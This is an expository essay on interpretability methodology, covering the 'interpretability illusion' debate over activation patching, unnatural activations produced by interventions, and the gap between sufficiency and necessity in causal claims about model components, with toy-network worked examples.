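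Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that has no effect by itself. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly *more* confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect, and it had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the copying heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

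They found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but not after they removed the ignored part of that direction. Successfully editing a fact in some layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stores the fact there.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Some of them had developed the search method and so had a stake in the answer. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next matrix maps to zero, so a faithful description of a representation will often include some of those directions.

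Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects directions nobody doubts. In the toy network, they split the direction of the third hidden value, (0, 0, 1), into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they patch with the remainder at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching with unit vectors. Rescaling the remainder to unit length brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues state that it would widen the gap. Even with rescaling, the check isn't much use in this network, because the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. With a single output, only one direction can affect it, and both remainders lie along that direction.

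Their criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is partly right. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage reduction can be trivial, since moving a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the preference without changing any answer. But on these prompts GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction would bring that down to about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial loss of confidence even if it rarely switches the answer. Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it might not work on any other.

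The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their interventions on the residual stream switched about 70% of answers, compared with 4% for those on the MLP. Both groups would advise an auditor not to report that this MLP carries the position of the name.

### Activations the model never produces

The toy patch is flawed because it sets h₂ to 2, although h₂ is always 0 in normal use. This flaw is easy to see from recorded activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) examines how often interventions produce unnatural activations and when this matters.

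Unnatural combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the activation (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between enough pairs will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found that three common methods produce activations that diverge from the model's natural ones in practice: adding a difference in means, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping the contents of a learned subspace. They stress that this divergence alone doesn't make the results wrong.

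Some divergence is harmless. If the next matrix maps the unnatural part to zero, its output does not change. If later layers respond only to whether a quantity is positive, an unusual positive value will not change what they do. Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A shift that cancels out across a whole layer does not affect a claim about the layer's output, but it could invalidate a claim about one weight inside the layer.

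Grant and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a small network that reads four numbers and has three ReLU neurons:

- Neuron 1 computes ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5).
- Neuron 2 computes ReLU(h₂ − 0.5).
- Neuron 3 computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network chooses class A if the sum of the three is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the effect of adding this difference to the activations of class B. The last row shows the average of the two A activations for comparison.

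| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

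Both shifts change the answer to A, so both look successful. But in the first, the change comes entirely from neuron 3, which never fires on natural activations of either class. Grant and colleagues show that such a neuron can also cause errors in other contexts. When they add a third class to the network, the same shift gives A in some contexts and the third class in others, where the unaltered network would never choose it. An auditor who tested the shift only in contexts where it gives A would have judged it safe.

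An auditor can look for this by comparing the altered activations with recorded natural ones and listing neurons that fire only after the intervention. The comparison can mislead, because an activation can lie between natural ones and still be unnatural. Grant and colleagues move the shifted activations to the nearest point between the two natural A activations, find that the answer no longer changes to A, and conclude that the divergence had caused the change. But that nearest point is the average in the last row, which the network never produces and doesn't classify as A.

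Their proposed correction trains the subspace search to avoid divergence. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the values the swap is meant to produce, and they penalise the search when the result is far from that average. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. On artificial data, training with only a version of the penalty cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, also without losing accuracy. The resulting subspaces worked better on classes left out of training.

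The correction relies on averages, so it could have the problem described in the last row of the table. It also requires the auditor to know which natural examples have the intended values, and it reduces both harmless and harmful divergence. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to tell the two apart.

### What a causal claim assumes

Interventions are still stronger evidence than static geometry. Wu and colleagues argue that recorded activations alone can't support strong causal claims, and cite work on GPT-2 XL in which neurons whose activations closely tracked a concept had little or no effect on predictions that used it. On this view, the remedy for a flawed intervention is a better one. The check on the output matrix is a partial exception. If that matrix is the only way out of the layer and maps a direction to zero, changing the activation along that direction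 cannot affect the output. An auditor can establish this from the weights alone.

Joshi and colleagues also rank interventions above observations, but they stress that a successful patch shows only that the patched components are sufficient to change the output. The model may not need them, and other components may have the same effect. Similarly, a steering vector that produces refusals controls the model's behaviour, but it may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. To argue that the vector corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation, an auditor would want evidence that it works on new kinds of prompts, leaves other behaviour unchanged and combines predictably with other interventions.

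In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. This figure depends partly on counting verbs such as "encodes" as causal.

A more pragmatic school, which includes Nanda, would judge interpretability methods by whether they succeed at well-chosen tasks, rather than by whether they have found the model's true variables. This suits an auditor who only needs to show that an edit reduces harmful answers on a particular set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues object that success on one set of prompts predicts success on another only if the method has found something the two sets have in common. They cite SAE probes that failed when the data changed.

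They endorse testing for both sufficiency and necessity. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that the two tests can disagree even when no component compensates for another. Suppose a model answers A when a score is positive and B when it is negative. The score is the sum of two components' contributions. On one prompt, each contributes 1, so the score is 2 and the model answers A. On another, each contributes −0.5, so the score is −1 and the model answers B.

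Copying either component's contribution from the first prompt into the second gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the answer changes to A. Setting either component to zero on the second prompt gives −0.5, and the answer stays B. The patch has a larger effect because it changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts (1.5), while the ablation changes it only by the size of the component's contribution on the second prompt (0.5).

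The theory assumes that the components' contributions add together, and in the small transformers Khemais trained, its predictions became less accurate as the ablated components interacted more. Where that assumption holds, an auditor who only patched would report that each component controls the answer, and one who only ablated would report that neither matters. An auditor who did both could report that patching either component can change the answer to A, and that the model still answers B when either one alone is ablated.
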